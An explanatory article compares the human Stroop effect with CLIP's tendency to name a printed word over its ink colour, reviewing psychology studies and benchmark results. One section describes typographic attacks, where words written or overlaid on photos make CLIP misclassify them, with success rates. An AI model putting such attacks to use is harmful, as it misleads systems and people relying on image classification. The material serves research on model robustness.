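# The Stroop Effect as an Analogy for Text Interference in Vision-Language Models

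## What is the Stroop effect, and why was CLIP compared with it?

The Stroop effect is a finding from experimental psychology that people take longer to name the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. If an adult who can read is shown the word RED in blue ink and asked for the ink color, they will nearly always say "blue", but they will take longer than they would for a plain blue square, and sometimes they will start to say "red" first. The effect is named after John Ridley Stroop, an American psychologist who described it in 1935. Erich Jaensch had published it in German in 1929, but Stroop's version became well known.

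Goh, Olah and colleagues tested CLIP on stimuli of this kind in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021), two months after OpenAI announced the model. CLIP takes an image and a list of short texts and returns the text that fits the image best. Given RED in blue ink and a list of color names, it often returns "red". The interference appears as a wrong answer rather than a delay. Goh and colleagues called the behavior "reminiscent of the Stroop effect", and other researchers have since run parts of the human experiments on models.

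At its weakest, the comparison means only that a written word interfered with a judgment about something else. Psychologists also know which of the two Stroop tasks suffers, by how much, and how days of practice change the effect. A model could show the same basic interference without matching any of these other findings, so the comparison depends on the details of what Stroop measured and what CLIP computes when it labels a picture.

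### Stroop's three experiments

By 1935 psychologists had known for about fifty years that people read the names of colors faster than they name the colors themselves, but they disagreed about why. James McKeen Cattell attributed the difference to practice in 1886, while Warner Brown argued in 1915 that practice was not the cause. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, put the two tasks in conflict within a single stimulus. Each of his test sheets held a hundred color words (red, blue, green, brown and purple), with each word printed equally often in the other four colors and never in its own. Students went through a sheet aloud as fast as they could while an experimenter timed them with a stopwatch.

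In the first experiment, seventy undergraduates read color words and ignored the ink. They took an average of 43.3 seconds to read a sheet printed in conflicting colors and 41.0 seconds to read the same words in black. Stroop dismissed the 2.3-second difference as unreliable, partly because of the conventions of his day. The difference was 3.64 times its "probable error", an old unit equal to about two thirds of a standard error. That is roughly 2.5 standard errors, which would pass the usual significance test today, so conflicting ink probably does slow reading slightly, by 5 or 6 percent.

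The second experiment used the same conflicting sheets but reversed the instruction, so that 100 students named the ink colors and ignored the words. For comparison, they also named the colors of solid squares laid out in the same order. On average, they took 63.3 seconds to name the colors of 100 squares and 110.3 seconds for 100 conflicting words. The difference of 47 seconds is a 74 percent increase, or nearly half a second per item. Stroop calculated that 99 percent of the students were slower on the words than the average student was on the squares.

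Errors are the only sign of interference that CLIP produces, but they played a small part in Stroop's results. Stroop told the students to correct every mistake. On the conflicting sheets, 59 percent left some uncorrected, an average of 2.6 each out of 200 responses. Across the whole group, less than one response in a hundred was an uncorrected error, compared with about one in five hundred for the squares. Stroop added a time penalty for each uncorrected error, which raised the average on the conflicting sheets by only 1.6 seconds. The interference therefore appeared almost entirely as added time. Some of that time went to correcting mistakes, but Stroop timed whole sheets, so his results can't separate hesitation from correction.

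Stroop's third experiment tested the effect of practice. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Arizona took part on fourteen test days. On eight consecutive test days, they named the ink colors of 200 conflicting words a day. Stroop tested them on naming plain colors and on reading before and after those eight days. The sheets were half as long as the earlier ones, so the times below are for fifty items instead of a hundred.

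| Task | Start (seconds per 50 items) | End (seconds per 50 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the ink of conflicting words | 49.6 | 32.8 |
| Naming plain colors | 28.7 | 24.7 |
| Reading words in conflicting ink | 19.4 | 34.8 |

Practice cut the extra time caused by the conflicting word (the first row minus the second) from 20.9 seconds to 8.1, or from 73 percent of the time for plain colors to 33 percent. The interference fell by more than half, but a good deal of it remained.

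The last row is unusual because the ink interfered with reading the words. After eight days of ignoring words, the students had become much worse at reading them, but when they took the reading test again the next day, their time fell to 22.0 seconds. Stroop took this to mean that reviving an old association is easier than strengthening a new one against it.

Stroop attributed the whole pattern to training. People have learned one response to a printed word, which is to read it. They have learned many responses to a color, such as admiring it, reaching for it or avoiding it, and naming it is just one of these. The stronger habit disturbs the weaker one much more than the reverse. The third experiment supports this account better than the first two because Stroop changed the amount of training and saw the balance between word and color shift. Later theorists have disputed much of his account,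 but it is still a natural starting point for a comparison with CLIP, since CLIP's responses to words also come from its training.

### Congruent, incongruent and neutral stimuli

Psychologists now call all of Stroop's colored words incongruent, because each word named a different color from its ink. In a congruent stimulus the word and ink match, as in RED in red ink. A neutral stimulus either has letters that don't name a possible answer or has no letters, like Stroop's squares. MacLeod's encyclopedia entry, *The Stroop Effect*, includes colored strings of the letter x in its illustration of the task. Other experimenters use unrelated words, such as "kid" in blue.

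Three comparisons follow from these stimuli. Interference is how much worse people do on incongruent stimuli than on neutral ones. Facilitation is how much better they do on congruent stimuli than on neutral ones. The congruency effect is the whole distance from congruent to incongruent, and so it is the sum of the other two. In terms of accuracy:

congruent − incongruent = (congruent − neutral) + (neutral − incongruent)

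As an invented example, suppose a model names the color correctly for 98 percent of congruent words, 90 percent of neutral ones and 40 percent of incongruent ones. The congruency effect is 58 points, of which 8 are facilitation and 50 are interference. If the neutral score were 45 percent instead, the congruency effect would still be 58 points, but nearly all of it would be facilitation. The right conclusion would then be that the model is bad at naming colors and does well on congruent words by reading them. Without a neutral condition, researchers could not distinguish these two cases, and could conclude only that the word affects accuracy, not whether it helps or hurts.

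Stroop used neutral stimuli but no congruent ones, so his study could not detect facilitation. His neutral stimuli were also a bit crude, because a solid square has a different shape from a word, more ink, and nothing to read. Some of the 47-second difference may therefore come from the presence of a word, whatever it names. MacLeod notes that people cannot ignore the word even when told to, and that interference grows with the word's relevance to the task. The choice of neutral stimulus therefore matters when measuring interference in either people or models.

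### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP ranks texts rather than naming colors as a speaker does. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length.

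The two encoders learned together from 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. At each training step, they receive a batch of images and matching captions. The training procedure adjusts both networks so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. Researchers call CLIP a contrastive model because it learns by contrasting right pairs with wrong ones.

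The standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v* it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

where the top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the vectors are at right angles.

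This is enough to sort pictures into categories that nobody trained the model on. A user writes down the candidate labels, puts each into a sentence like "A photo of a dog", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The picture goes through the image encoder. The label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture is the answer. The name for this is zero-shot classification, and the sentence around the label is the prompt. To get percentages, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a scale factor *s* and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one:

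share of label *k* = exp(*s* · cos(*u*, *v*ₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s* · cos(*u*, *v*ⱼ))

The exponential makes small differences in similarity look large. Suppose the picture is the word RED in blue ink, the scale factor is 100, and the similarities (again invented) are 0.27 for "red", 0.25 for "blue" and 0.20 for "green". The shares are then about 88 percent for "red", 12 percent for "blue" and 0.1 percent for "green". In this example the ink affected the image vector, since "blue" scores well above "green", and "blue" trails "red" by only 0.02, yet the output looks nearly certain. A percentage from CLIP is therefore a poor guide to how heavily the word outweighed the color inside the model. A count of right and wrong answers is even worse, because it leaves out the margin.

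Another difference from Stroop's setup is that CLIP's image encoder receives no instruction. Stroop's first two experiments used the same colored sheets and differed only in whether people were told to read the word or name the ink. CLIP encodes the ink, the letters, and everything else in the picture into one vector before comparing it with any label. Something like "ignore the word" could only be included in the wording of the labels.

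### Why CLIP reads at all

CLIP learned to read text in images, though nobody set out to teach it to. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed the model, with first noticing that it was learning to do so. It probably learned because captions often repeat the words visible in an image. People who post a picture of a book cover tend to type out the title, and a photo of a shop front often comes with the name of the shop. A network that has to match a batch of images to their captions can do so more easily if it can read those words. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, a paper from 2025, attributes the influence of text on such models to captions "that echo visible words rather than describing content". Radford and colleagues also report that digitally rendered text was common in the training set, which gave CLIP many examples to learn from.

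By looking at individual neurons, the units that make up the layers of the image encoder, Goh and colleagues found that CLIP links written words to their subjects rather than only picking up on letter shapes. Many of these neurons respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photos of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the written word "spider". The researchers call such units multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to both a particular actress and her written name. By comparison, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image network, responds to faces but not significantly to text.

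One of the neurons directly relevant to the Stroop comparison responds to the color yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Later stages of the model therefore can't use that neuron's activation alone to distinguish the color from the words. This is a plausible source of the confusion, but a single neuron is weak evidence, and CLIP represents most things with combinations of many neurons.

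CLIP's ability to read also depends on its training data. Its captions were mostly English, and it learned some French, German and Spanish words. Goh and colleagues found no case in which it understood a word in a non-Latin script. It recognized Arabic or Chinese writing only as belonging to a region of the world. A person who has never learned Chinese is in much the same position, and Stroop would presumably have expected Chinese color words to cause such a person no interference. To that extent, his training account applies quite well to CLIP.

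### Writing the wrong name on things

Once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford suggested trying to fool it with text. Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on ordinary objects, including an apple, and photographed them. The wrong label often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack, in which someone places written words in a scene to make a model misclassify what is there. Other ways to trick image classifiers had existed for years, but most needed a computer to work out the pattern of pixels. OpenAI pointed out when it announced the result that this attack needs only pen and paper.

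Handwritten labels demonstrate the attack well but are a poor way to measure it, so the team automated it. They used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand categories, and laid a word over each picture eight times, keeping the positions and lettering style the same throughout. In one example, CLIP's top label for a photo of a chihuahua is "Chihuahua", at 17.5 percent. When "pizza" is written across the photo, CLIP gives 83.7 percent to "pizza" and 1.5 percent to "Chihuahua".

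For each attack they ran 1,000 images and counted a success when the top answer changed to the category they were aiming for. Images that the model had already put in that category did not count. These are four of the results:

| Target category | Text on the image | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
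| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Without any text, the model had classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly. The lettering may well have caused some of the errors by hiding part of the object, but that alone would have scattered the answers over many categories instead of leading the model to label a thousand assorted photographs as waste containers. The team also counted a success only when the model answered with the category named by the text. These errors resemble that of a student in Stroop's experiment who says "red" when the word "red" is printed in blue ink.

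Two features of these numbers limit their comparison with the Stroop effect. First, Goh and colleagues obtained them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to CLIP's image features using labeled examples, rather than with zero-shot classification. They did confirm that zero-shot attacks also work. Second, they selected words that were likely to be disruptive, which Stroop did not do with his five. They found some, including "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text, and others by searching the ImageNet category names for short ones that worked well. The table therefore shows the effect of good attacks, and the average effect of a wrong word on a picture is presumably lower.

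Three of the four texts, such as "meow" for a cat, do not name anything in the category list. They work by association, which fits the team's finding that a neuron responding to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs.

### The comparison of 2021

In Stroop's materials, the word and the color belong to the same marks on the page, so covering one also hides the other. A wrong word on a photograph is separate from the pictured object, and psychologists have a different name, picture-word interference, for the added difficulty of naming a picture with a conflicting word on it. Goh and colleagues also ran a second, much smaller test that was closer to Stroop's. They gave CLIP color words in conflicting colors and had it classify them by color, this time using zero-shot classification.

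"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that CLIP had a very high error rate on the test, which it describes in a few sentences at the end of a long article. The comparison it draws is modest. People are slower and make more errors when an image carries an incongruent label, and CLIP makes errors when text conflicts with the picture. The article also notes the main difference, which is that people can take more time when the task is harder, while CLIP cannot and makes mistakes instead.

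This is because an image passes through CLIP's encoder once, in a fixed series of steps, and a hard image gets the same number of steps as an easy one. Stroop's students, by contrast, could stop, notice that they were about to say "red", and say "blue". They took 74 percent longer and got more than 99 percent of the colors right in the end. If Stroop had forced them to answer as fast as they did for plain squares, they would surely have made many more errors, and their results might have looked more like CLIP's. It is also possible that they would still have named most of the colors correctly, and that CLIP's bias toward the word is far stronger than theirs.

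The 2021 article cannot settle that because it was a demonstration. It did not include neutral words as a baseline or human participants doing the same task, and it left counting CLIP's errors on color words to later studies.

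## How often does CLIP name the word instead of the color?

When a clearly printed color word appears in conflicting ink on a white background, CLIP names the ink color about one time in five or six, and nearly all its other answers are the written word. These figures come from two studies, as the 2021 article did not include such counts.

### Half a million colored words

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 495,000 images of color words. They printed each of eleven basic color names in the ten other colors, on nine backgrounds that matched neither the word nor the ink. They made 500 versions of each combination of word, ink and background, varying the font, size and position. CLIP then chose among the eleven colors, each inserted into the sentence "The word is written in {} font". Of the five wordings they tried, this was the one with which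 CLIP least often named the word instead of the ink color.

The white-background test is the closest to Stroop's sheets. CLIP gave the color of the ink for 16.7 percent of the images, the written word for 81.1 percent, and some other color for 2.2 percent. Random guessing among the eleven labels would name the ink color correctly 9.1 percent of the time, so CLIP did a bit less than twice as well as chance.

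CLIP evidently registers the ink color but usually ranks the word above it. On the 18.9 percent of images where CLIP did not answer with the word, it named the ink color almost nine times in ten. A model with no information about the ink would have done so about one time in ten, because ten labels remain once the word is excluded.

On colored backgrounds, CLIP named the ink color for only 2.35 percent of the images, the word for 59.5 percent and the background color for 38 percent. The ink score is far below chance because both the word and the large area of a third color drew answers away from the ink. When CLIP didn't answer with the word, it now almost always gave the background color, although the sentence was about the font. Stroop's sheets had no colored background, so the white-background figures are the better comparison with his experiment.

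### Two questions about each picture

Arias and colleagues left out congruent words, so nobody can calculate a congruency effect from their data. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes some. Its basic set has 100 images, with ten color names each printed in all ten colors (the same colors as before, minus white). Ten images are congruent and ninety are incongruent. All use the same font on a white background.

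The researchers scored every image twice. In one round CLIP chose among ten sentences of the form "The text says red", and in the other among ten of the form "The text is written in red color". A model that could use both kinds of information would score 100 percent in both rounds. They also tested SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive model from Google, and ran CLIP on a larger set of images with varied textures, tones, brightness and positions.

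| Model and images | Correct word | Correct ink |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 10 congruent | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP, 90 incongruent | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| CLIP, 23,338 varied images (all but 10 incongruent) | 99.5% | 15.9% |
| SigLIP-2, 10 congruent | 100% | 100% |
| SigLIP-2, 90 incongruent | 100% | 5.6% |

Both models read the words almost perfectly. On the ink question, CLIP got 18 of the 90 incongruent images right and SigLIP-2 got 5, where guessing would get 9. SigLIP-2, the newer model, did worse than CLIP and fell below chance for the same reason CLIP did on colored backgrounds.

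The 20 percent figure is not very firm. Elsewhere in the same paper, Teker and colleagues report that CLIP named the ink color for 12.2 percent of high-contrast incongruent words and the written word for 87.8 percent. That is 11 ink-color answers out of 90 images instead of 18. Small details of the test seem to move the score by several points, and at low contrast, where the word is harder to read, the ink-color score rises to 32 percent. Still, their main white-background result of 20 percent is close to the 16.7 percent that Arias and colleagues found.

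### An effect of eighty points, more or less

The congruency effect, which is the congruent score minus the incongruent score, is 80 percentage points for CLIP and 94 for SigLIP-2. Both effects are very large, but one of the two scores used to calculate each is based on only ten images.

CLIP named the color of all ten congruent words correctly, but ten images are too few to estimate its true accuracy precisely. A model with a true accuracy of 75 percent would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen, and the 95 percent confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 69 percent. CLIP's congruency effect could therefore be closer to 50 points than 80. The effect is probably larger than that, since a model can get a congruent word right by either reading the word or recognizing the color, but a sample this small can't confirm it.

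The larger set doesn't fix the problem, because it adds more than 23,000 incongruent images and no congruent ones. It may even make the subtraction less reliable, since Teker and colleagues varied the texture and brightness of the incongruent images but kept the ten congruent ones clean. Some of the resulting 84-point difference could come from the harder images instead of the conflict between word and color.

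More congruent images would still leave a gap, because a model can get those right just by reading, and the study has no true neutral condition. The nearest thing is a set of scrambled nonwords, such as GRIV, for which CLIP named the ink about 78 percent of the time. Taking that as the neutral score gives

100 − 20 = (100 − 78) + (78 − 20)

or 22 points of facilitation and 58 of interference. The split is rough, since some of the nonwords look a good deal like color names, but it suggests that most of the effect is harm done by the conflicting word.

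### CLIP's trouble with black, white and gray

CLIP's ink scores might also be low because it is bad at naming certain colors, even when the picture contains no text.

Arias and colleagues found this kind of weakness before they tested CLIP on images containing words. They generated 440,000 images of a plain shape, such as a triangle or a circle, on a plain background of a different color. In their first experiment the labels were only color names, so CLIP could name the color of either the shape or the background. When only one of the two was black, white or gray, CLIP usually named the other color. It named the shape's color 91 percent of the time when only the background was black, white or gray, and the background's color 99.7 percent of the time when only the shape was.

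The second experiment used prompts about one part of the picture, such as "The color of the object is {}". When the shape and the background were both colorful, CLIP gave the right color for the shape 83 percent of the time. When the shape was black, white or gray on a colorful background, CLIP was right less than 0.2 percent of the time and named the background color instead. Prompts about the background produced a similar pattern, with CLIP right 81 percent of the time when both were colorful and 5 percent when only the shape was.

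Arias and colleagues guess that black, white and gray are so common as image backgrounds that CLIP never learned to treat them as colors. They did not test this, but it fits how people write captions. Someone describing a red cup on a white table is likely to mention the red but may well not mention the white.

This matters for the Stroop tests because both sets of images include black and gray ink. A wrong answer to RED in black ink could come from the word's interference or from CLIP's usual failure to answer "black". Arias and colleagues break down their results by color. Assuming each ink color appeared equally often on the white backgrounds, CLIP correctly named black and gray ink about 10 percent of the time, and green, its best color, about 26 percent. Dropping black and gray raises the overall score from 16.7 percent to only 18.5 percent.

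The same check on the smaller benchmark gives a similar result. The ink was black or gray in 18 of the 90 incongruent images. Even if CLIP missed all of those, it got only 18 of the other 72 right, or 25 percent. The confound therefore explains only a small part of the failure on white backgrounds.

CLIP answered with the background color for 38 percent of images on average, but the rate varied widely with the background. By the same calculation, it was about 0.1 percent on white backgrounds, roughly a third on green, and 87 percent on purple.

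The plain shapes also offer a baseline, much like Stroop's solid squares. CLIP named the color correctly 93 percent of the time for colorful shapes on a black, white or gray background, and 18.5 percent of the time for colorful lettering on white that spelled a conflicting word. The shapes differ from the lettering in other ways besides having no word, and the two tests used different sentences, so the 74-point gap doesn't measure interference alone. But CLIP can clearly name these colors when there is nothing to read.

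### How often people make the same mistake

People rarely name the word instead of the color. Augustinova, Parris and Ferrand (2019), in *The Loci of Stroop Interference and Facilitation Effects*, showed 36 French psychology students color words in four colors. The students did the task once by saying the color aloud and once by pressing a colored key. Each word stayed on the screen until they answered or two seconds had passed. Unlike the two CLIP studies, this one included neutral words, such as "dog".

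| Ink named correctly | Congruent | Neutral word | Incongruent | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 99.7% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 6.8 points |
| People, pressing keys | 98.2% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 1.3 points |
| CLIP | 100% | – | 20.0% | 80 points |
| SigLIP-2 | 100% | – | 5.6% | 94.4 points |

Incongruent words mostly slowed people down. People took 645 milliseconds on average to say the color when the word was congruent and 819 when it was incongruent, an increase of 27 percent.

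Seven percent is a fairly high error rate for this task. In the Stroop experiment in *Attention for speaking*, people made errors on 2.9 percent of incongruent words and 0.7 percent of congruent ones. In an online version in *QRTEngine*, a paper about software for timing responses over the web, the error rates were 2 percent and 0.3 percent. People got fewer than one in ten incongruent words wrong in all of these experiments, whereas CLIP gets about eight in ten wrong.

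### What would make the comparison fair?

A side-by-side comparison of those numbers may not show that CLIP lacks something people have. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, urges caution about such conclusions. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. For example, babies apparently expect things to fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control hides this knowledge by making them drop their toys.

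Firestone proposes giving humans and machines the same constraints where possible, and adapting the task to each where it isn't. One constraint on machines is a fixed list of answers. Some image networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who have to choose from a short list of the same labels tend to agree with the network more often than chance, which makes its answers look less bizarre.

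The students and the models also chose from different numbers of answers. The French students had four colors, so guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, compared with about a tenth for the models. It would be easy to give both the same four colors. It would also help to record CLIP's full ranking of labels instead of only the top one. If the ink color nearly always comes second, CLIP detects both the word and the color but has trouble choosing between them, as the results on white backgrounds suggest.

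The task may also suit people better than CLIP, because people understand that they are supposed to ignore the word. CLIP learned from captions that often repeat the words in a picture, so "red" is a reasonable answer given its training, even though Stroop's experiment counts it as a mistake. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn more generally that a human point of view can distort how we interpret such results.

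Firestone doesn't discuss neutral stimuli, but the same reasoning supports using them. The choice of neutral stimulus affects the measured interference. In Augustinova and colleagues' spoken task, it was 124 milliseconds measured against neutral words and 168 against rows of the letter X. *Not All Stroop-Type Tasks Are Alike*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging experiments, separates studies with a neutral baseline from those with a congruent one because the two comparisons measure different mixtures of processes. For CLIP, a good start would be ordinary words such as "dog", in the same fonts, sizes and inks as the color names.

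Time is the hardest thing to equalize between people and CLIP, because CLIP cannot take longer over a hard image. Firestone suggests showing people pictures very briefly so that they must rely on fast, early vision, which is probably the closest human counterpart to a single pass through a network. Neither of the CLIP studies tested people.

Hurrying may make people more prone to Stroop errors. In a Stroop task in *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes*, people answered unusually fast, averaging 417 milliseconds for congruent stimuli and 472 for incongruent ones. They got 2.9 percent of the congruent stimuli and 17.5 percent of the incongruent ones wrong. That difference of nearly 15 points is about twice the congruency effect for the French students who spoke their answers. The two groups did different versions of the task, so speed may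 not fully explain why their results differed. If it does, time pressure accounts for some of the gap between people and CLIP, but CLIP is still wrong far more often than these fast responders, about four times in five.

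## Is reading automatic in CLIP as it is in people?

Psychology textbooks usually explain the Stroop effect by saying that reading is automatic. Skilled readers can't look at a word without reading it, even when reading slows them down. CLIP also seems unable to ignore a word, but "automatic" covers several properties, and CLIP has some of them for reasons that have little to do with how people read.

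*Automaticity*, a review of the psychological research by Moors (2016), distinguishes several properties of automatic processes. A process is unintended if it runs without a goal to run it, and hard to stop if it runs despite a goal to prevent or interrupt it. It is efficient if it needs little attention, and fast if it takes little time. Moors also lists unconsciousness, for which there is no agreed test in a model. Moors argues that a process can have some of these properties without the others, although some theorists have treated them as always occurring together, and that each property depends on the conditions under which the process runs. For example, reading could be fast and unintended but still possible to stop.

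### The evidence from people

Stroop's students were trying to name the ink colors quickly, but the words slowed them by 47 seconds a sheet. This suggests that they read the words without meaning to and found it hard to stop. However, Besner and MacLeod (2024) point out in *On the Association Between Intention and Visual Word Identification* that people in these experiments rarely say the word aloud, so they are at least stopping the wrong response.

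Interference also depends on literacy. Children who can't yet read show little or none. It appears in the first years of school, peaks around second or third grade, and then declines into adulthood. The rise fits the idea that practice makes reading automatic. The decline is harder to explain that way, because adults read better than eight-year-olds. Psychologists usually attribute it to improving self-control. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), learning to read also reorganizes the visual cortex, with effects reaching back to V1, the first cortical area to process visual input.

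### Coloring a single letter

Besner, Stolz and Boutilier (1997), in *The Stroop effect and the myth of automaticity*, challenged the textbook account by changing how much of the word was colored. Sixty-four students at the University of Waterloo pressed a key for the color they saw. Sometimes the whole word was colored, and sometimes only one letter was, with the rest in gray. If people always read a word through to its meaning, the number of colored letters shouldn't affect the interference.

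Half the words in this experiment were congruent. Besner and colleagues suspected that these words encouraged reading, since reading a congruent word gives the right answer. In a second experiment, with 64 new students, they replaced the congruent words with nonwords such as "grend".

| Average response time (milliseconds) | Whole word colored | One letter colored |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, incongruent words | 789 | 793 |
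| Experiment 1, congruent words | 686 | 721 |
| Difference | 103 | 72 |
| Experiment 2, incongruent words | 777 | 783 |
| Experiment 2, nonwords | 743 | 784 |
| Difference | 34 | −1 |

Coloring one letter cut the congruency effect by about a third in the first experiment and removed the interference in the second. However, response times for incongruent words hardly changed. The differences shrank because people became 35 to 41 milliseconds slower on the congruent words and the nonwords. A single colored letter is probably harder to find, which would slow every response. If so, times for incongruent words stayed about the same only because reduced interference offset the slowdown. This interpretation is reasonable but indirect.

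The results count against the claim that nothing can prevent a skilled reader from processing a word's meaning. But preventing this required changing the display, and most of the Stroop effect remained when some words were congruent.

### Suggestion and attention

Raz, Shapiro and colleagues (2002), in *Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference*, compared 16 highly suggestible people with 16 less suggestible ones, with and without a posthypnotic suggestion, an instruction given under hypnosis that takes effect afterwards. They told participants that the words would look like an unfamiliar foreign language. With the suggestion, the Stroop effect disappeared in the highly suggestible group.

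Raz, Landzberg and colleagues, in *Posthypnotic suggestion and the modulation of Stroop interference under cycloplegia*, tested whether the suggestion worked by making people let their eyes go out of focus. They used eye drops to prevent the eyes from adjusting their focus, and the suggestion still worked.

Besner and MacLeod describe a later study, by Augustinova and Ferrand in 2012, in which the suggestion only reduced the standard effect. It did not reduce the interference from words such as "sky", which bring a color to mind without naming one. If "sky" in red ink still slows people down, they must still be reading it, so the suggestion may help them resist the wrong answer without stopping them from reading. Hypnosis may not be necessary, since highly suggestible people can reduce the interference by about as much when an experimenter asks them to.

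Reading is not always fast and efficient, either. Besner and MacLeod note that words like "sky" cause no interference in roughly the fastest quarter of responses. The Psychonomic Society's *When red is so red you don’t mind the blue* describes an experiment by Robidoux and Besner in which people named the color of a patch with a separate color word nearby. The word interfered when the patch was a plain frame of one color, but had no effect when the patch contained more than one color, which held people's attention on it. Reading a word evidently takes some attention, though people usually have enough to spare.

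### CLIP has no way to skip a word

CLIP's image encoder produces its vector before any label comes in, so changing the labels can't change that vector. When Teker and colleagues tested CLIP on the word in one round and the ink color in another, it used the same image vector both times. The wording of the labels can affect which information in that vector decides the answer, but not whether the encoder reads the word.

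Reading in CLIP is therefore unintended, and no choice of labels can stop it. CLIP meets these two criteria more strictly than people do, but only trivially, because it has no goals. By Moors's definition, everything it does is unintended, and a pocket calculator's addition is automatic in the same way. The human result is interesting because people intend not to read the words and usually read them anyway.

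Speed is hard to compare because every image goes through the same number of steps, but we can find out at which step the reading happens. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. Their image encoders cut a picture into patches and process them in a series of layers, while an extra vector, called the class token, gathers information about the whole picture. The researchers wrote wrong labels on photographs and trained two simple classifiers on the class token at each layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word.

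Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and ended above 99 percent. So reading happens late in these models' processing, but it happens for every image.

Nobody has tested how well CLIP reads while doing a second task, and it isn't clear what a second task would be for such a network. The closest evidence is that CLIP read almost every word in Teker and colleagues' large set despite the varied textures and brightness, so visual clutter does little to disrupt its reading.

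### Making the word hard to see

Making the word illegible also keeps CLIP from reading it. Teker and colleagues lowered the contrast between the letters and the background. CLIP answered with the written word for 87.8 percent of incongruent images at high contrast, 83.3 percent at medium, 67.8 percent at low, and 0 percent when the letters blended completely into the background.

In that last condition CLIP named the color correctly every time, but the picture was presumably little more than a block of one color. The low-contrast result is more informative, because CLIP still chose the word two-thirds of the time when the letters were faint.

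The same manipulation gave erratic results for SigLIP-2. Labels about the word outscored labels about the color for 22 percent of images at low contrast, but for 33 percent when the letters were invisible, a result that can't be due to reading. All the percentages in this test are multiples of one ninth, so it may have used as few as nine images.

Teker and colleagues also changed the size of the letters. Their published scores include the ten congruent images, for which the word and the ink are the same answer. Assuming CLIP got all ten of those right, its answers to the 90 incongruent images were:

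| Font size | Written word | Ink color |
|---|---|---|
| 48 points | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 72 points | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 90 points | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| 108 points | 74.4% | 25.6% |

At 108 points, CLIP answers with the written word less often because the text runs off the edge of the image. The cropping probably starts at smaller sizes, since the images are only 256 pixels wide. If one point equals one pixel, as in many drawing programs, ORANGE in 90-point capitals doesn't fit. A narrow font, which takes up less room, brings the share of word answers back up to 96.7 percent, while bold and light lettering make almost no difference.

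Cropping therefore explains at least part of the size effect. The main benchmark used 90-point letters, so it may understate how often CLIP's answer matches the written word when the whole word is visible.

### Nonwords as a neutral condition

Changing the letters so they no longer spell a color tests reading without making anything harder to see. Teker and colleagues gave CLIP 500 images of scrambled nonwords, such as GRIV and BLIR. CLIP named the ink color in 389 of them, or 78 percent. The earlier rough estimate of 58 points of interference uses this figure.

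That estimate is probably too low. In another 49 images, CLIP's answer matched both the ink and the color word that the letters resemble, as with BLIR in blue ink. Those answers were correct too, but the letters may have helped, so it is fairest to leave them out. CLIP then named the ink for 389 of the remaining 451 images, or 86 percent. With its 20 percent score on incongruent words from the main test,

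interference = neutral − incongruent = 86 − 20 = 66 points

If we use the 12.2 percent score from the high-contrast test instead, the figure rises to 74 points. That score may be the better match because Teker and colleagues used the same sentence for the labels in the contrast and nonword tests. With either score, the interference is at least ten times the 6.4 points that the French students showed when they spoke their answers.

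The nonwords were not perfectly neutral. In 28 images, CLIP gave the color whose name the letters resembled, such as "green" for GRIV in red ink. It gave some other wrong color in 34 images, but those errors were spread over eight colors, so the lookalike color was a far more common error than any other single color. Near-words affect people too. In Besner and colleagues' first experiment, misspellings that sound like color words, such as "bloo", produced a congruency effect of 67 milliseconds.

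A further test makes it less likely that the 86 percent reflects an ability to ignore letters. Teker and colleagues printed the invented word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colors. CLIP chose it every time. It had presumably read GRIV as well, but "griv" was not among the labels, so the ink color was the best match available. CLIP's apparent ability to ignore a nonword therefore depends on which labels it is given. A person asked for an ink color would be unlikely to answer "zarp", because they would know that it isn't a color.

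### Switching off the reading

Engineers can stop CLIP from reading by changing the network, though users can't. Its layers contain attention heads, small units that determine how much each patch of the picture contributes to the class token. Hufe and colleagues placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention that went to that area. The share was unusually high in a few heads, all in the second half of the network.

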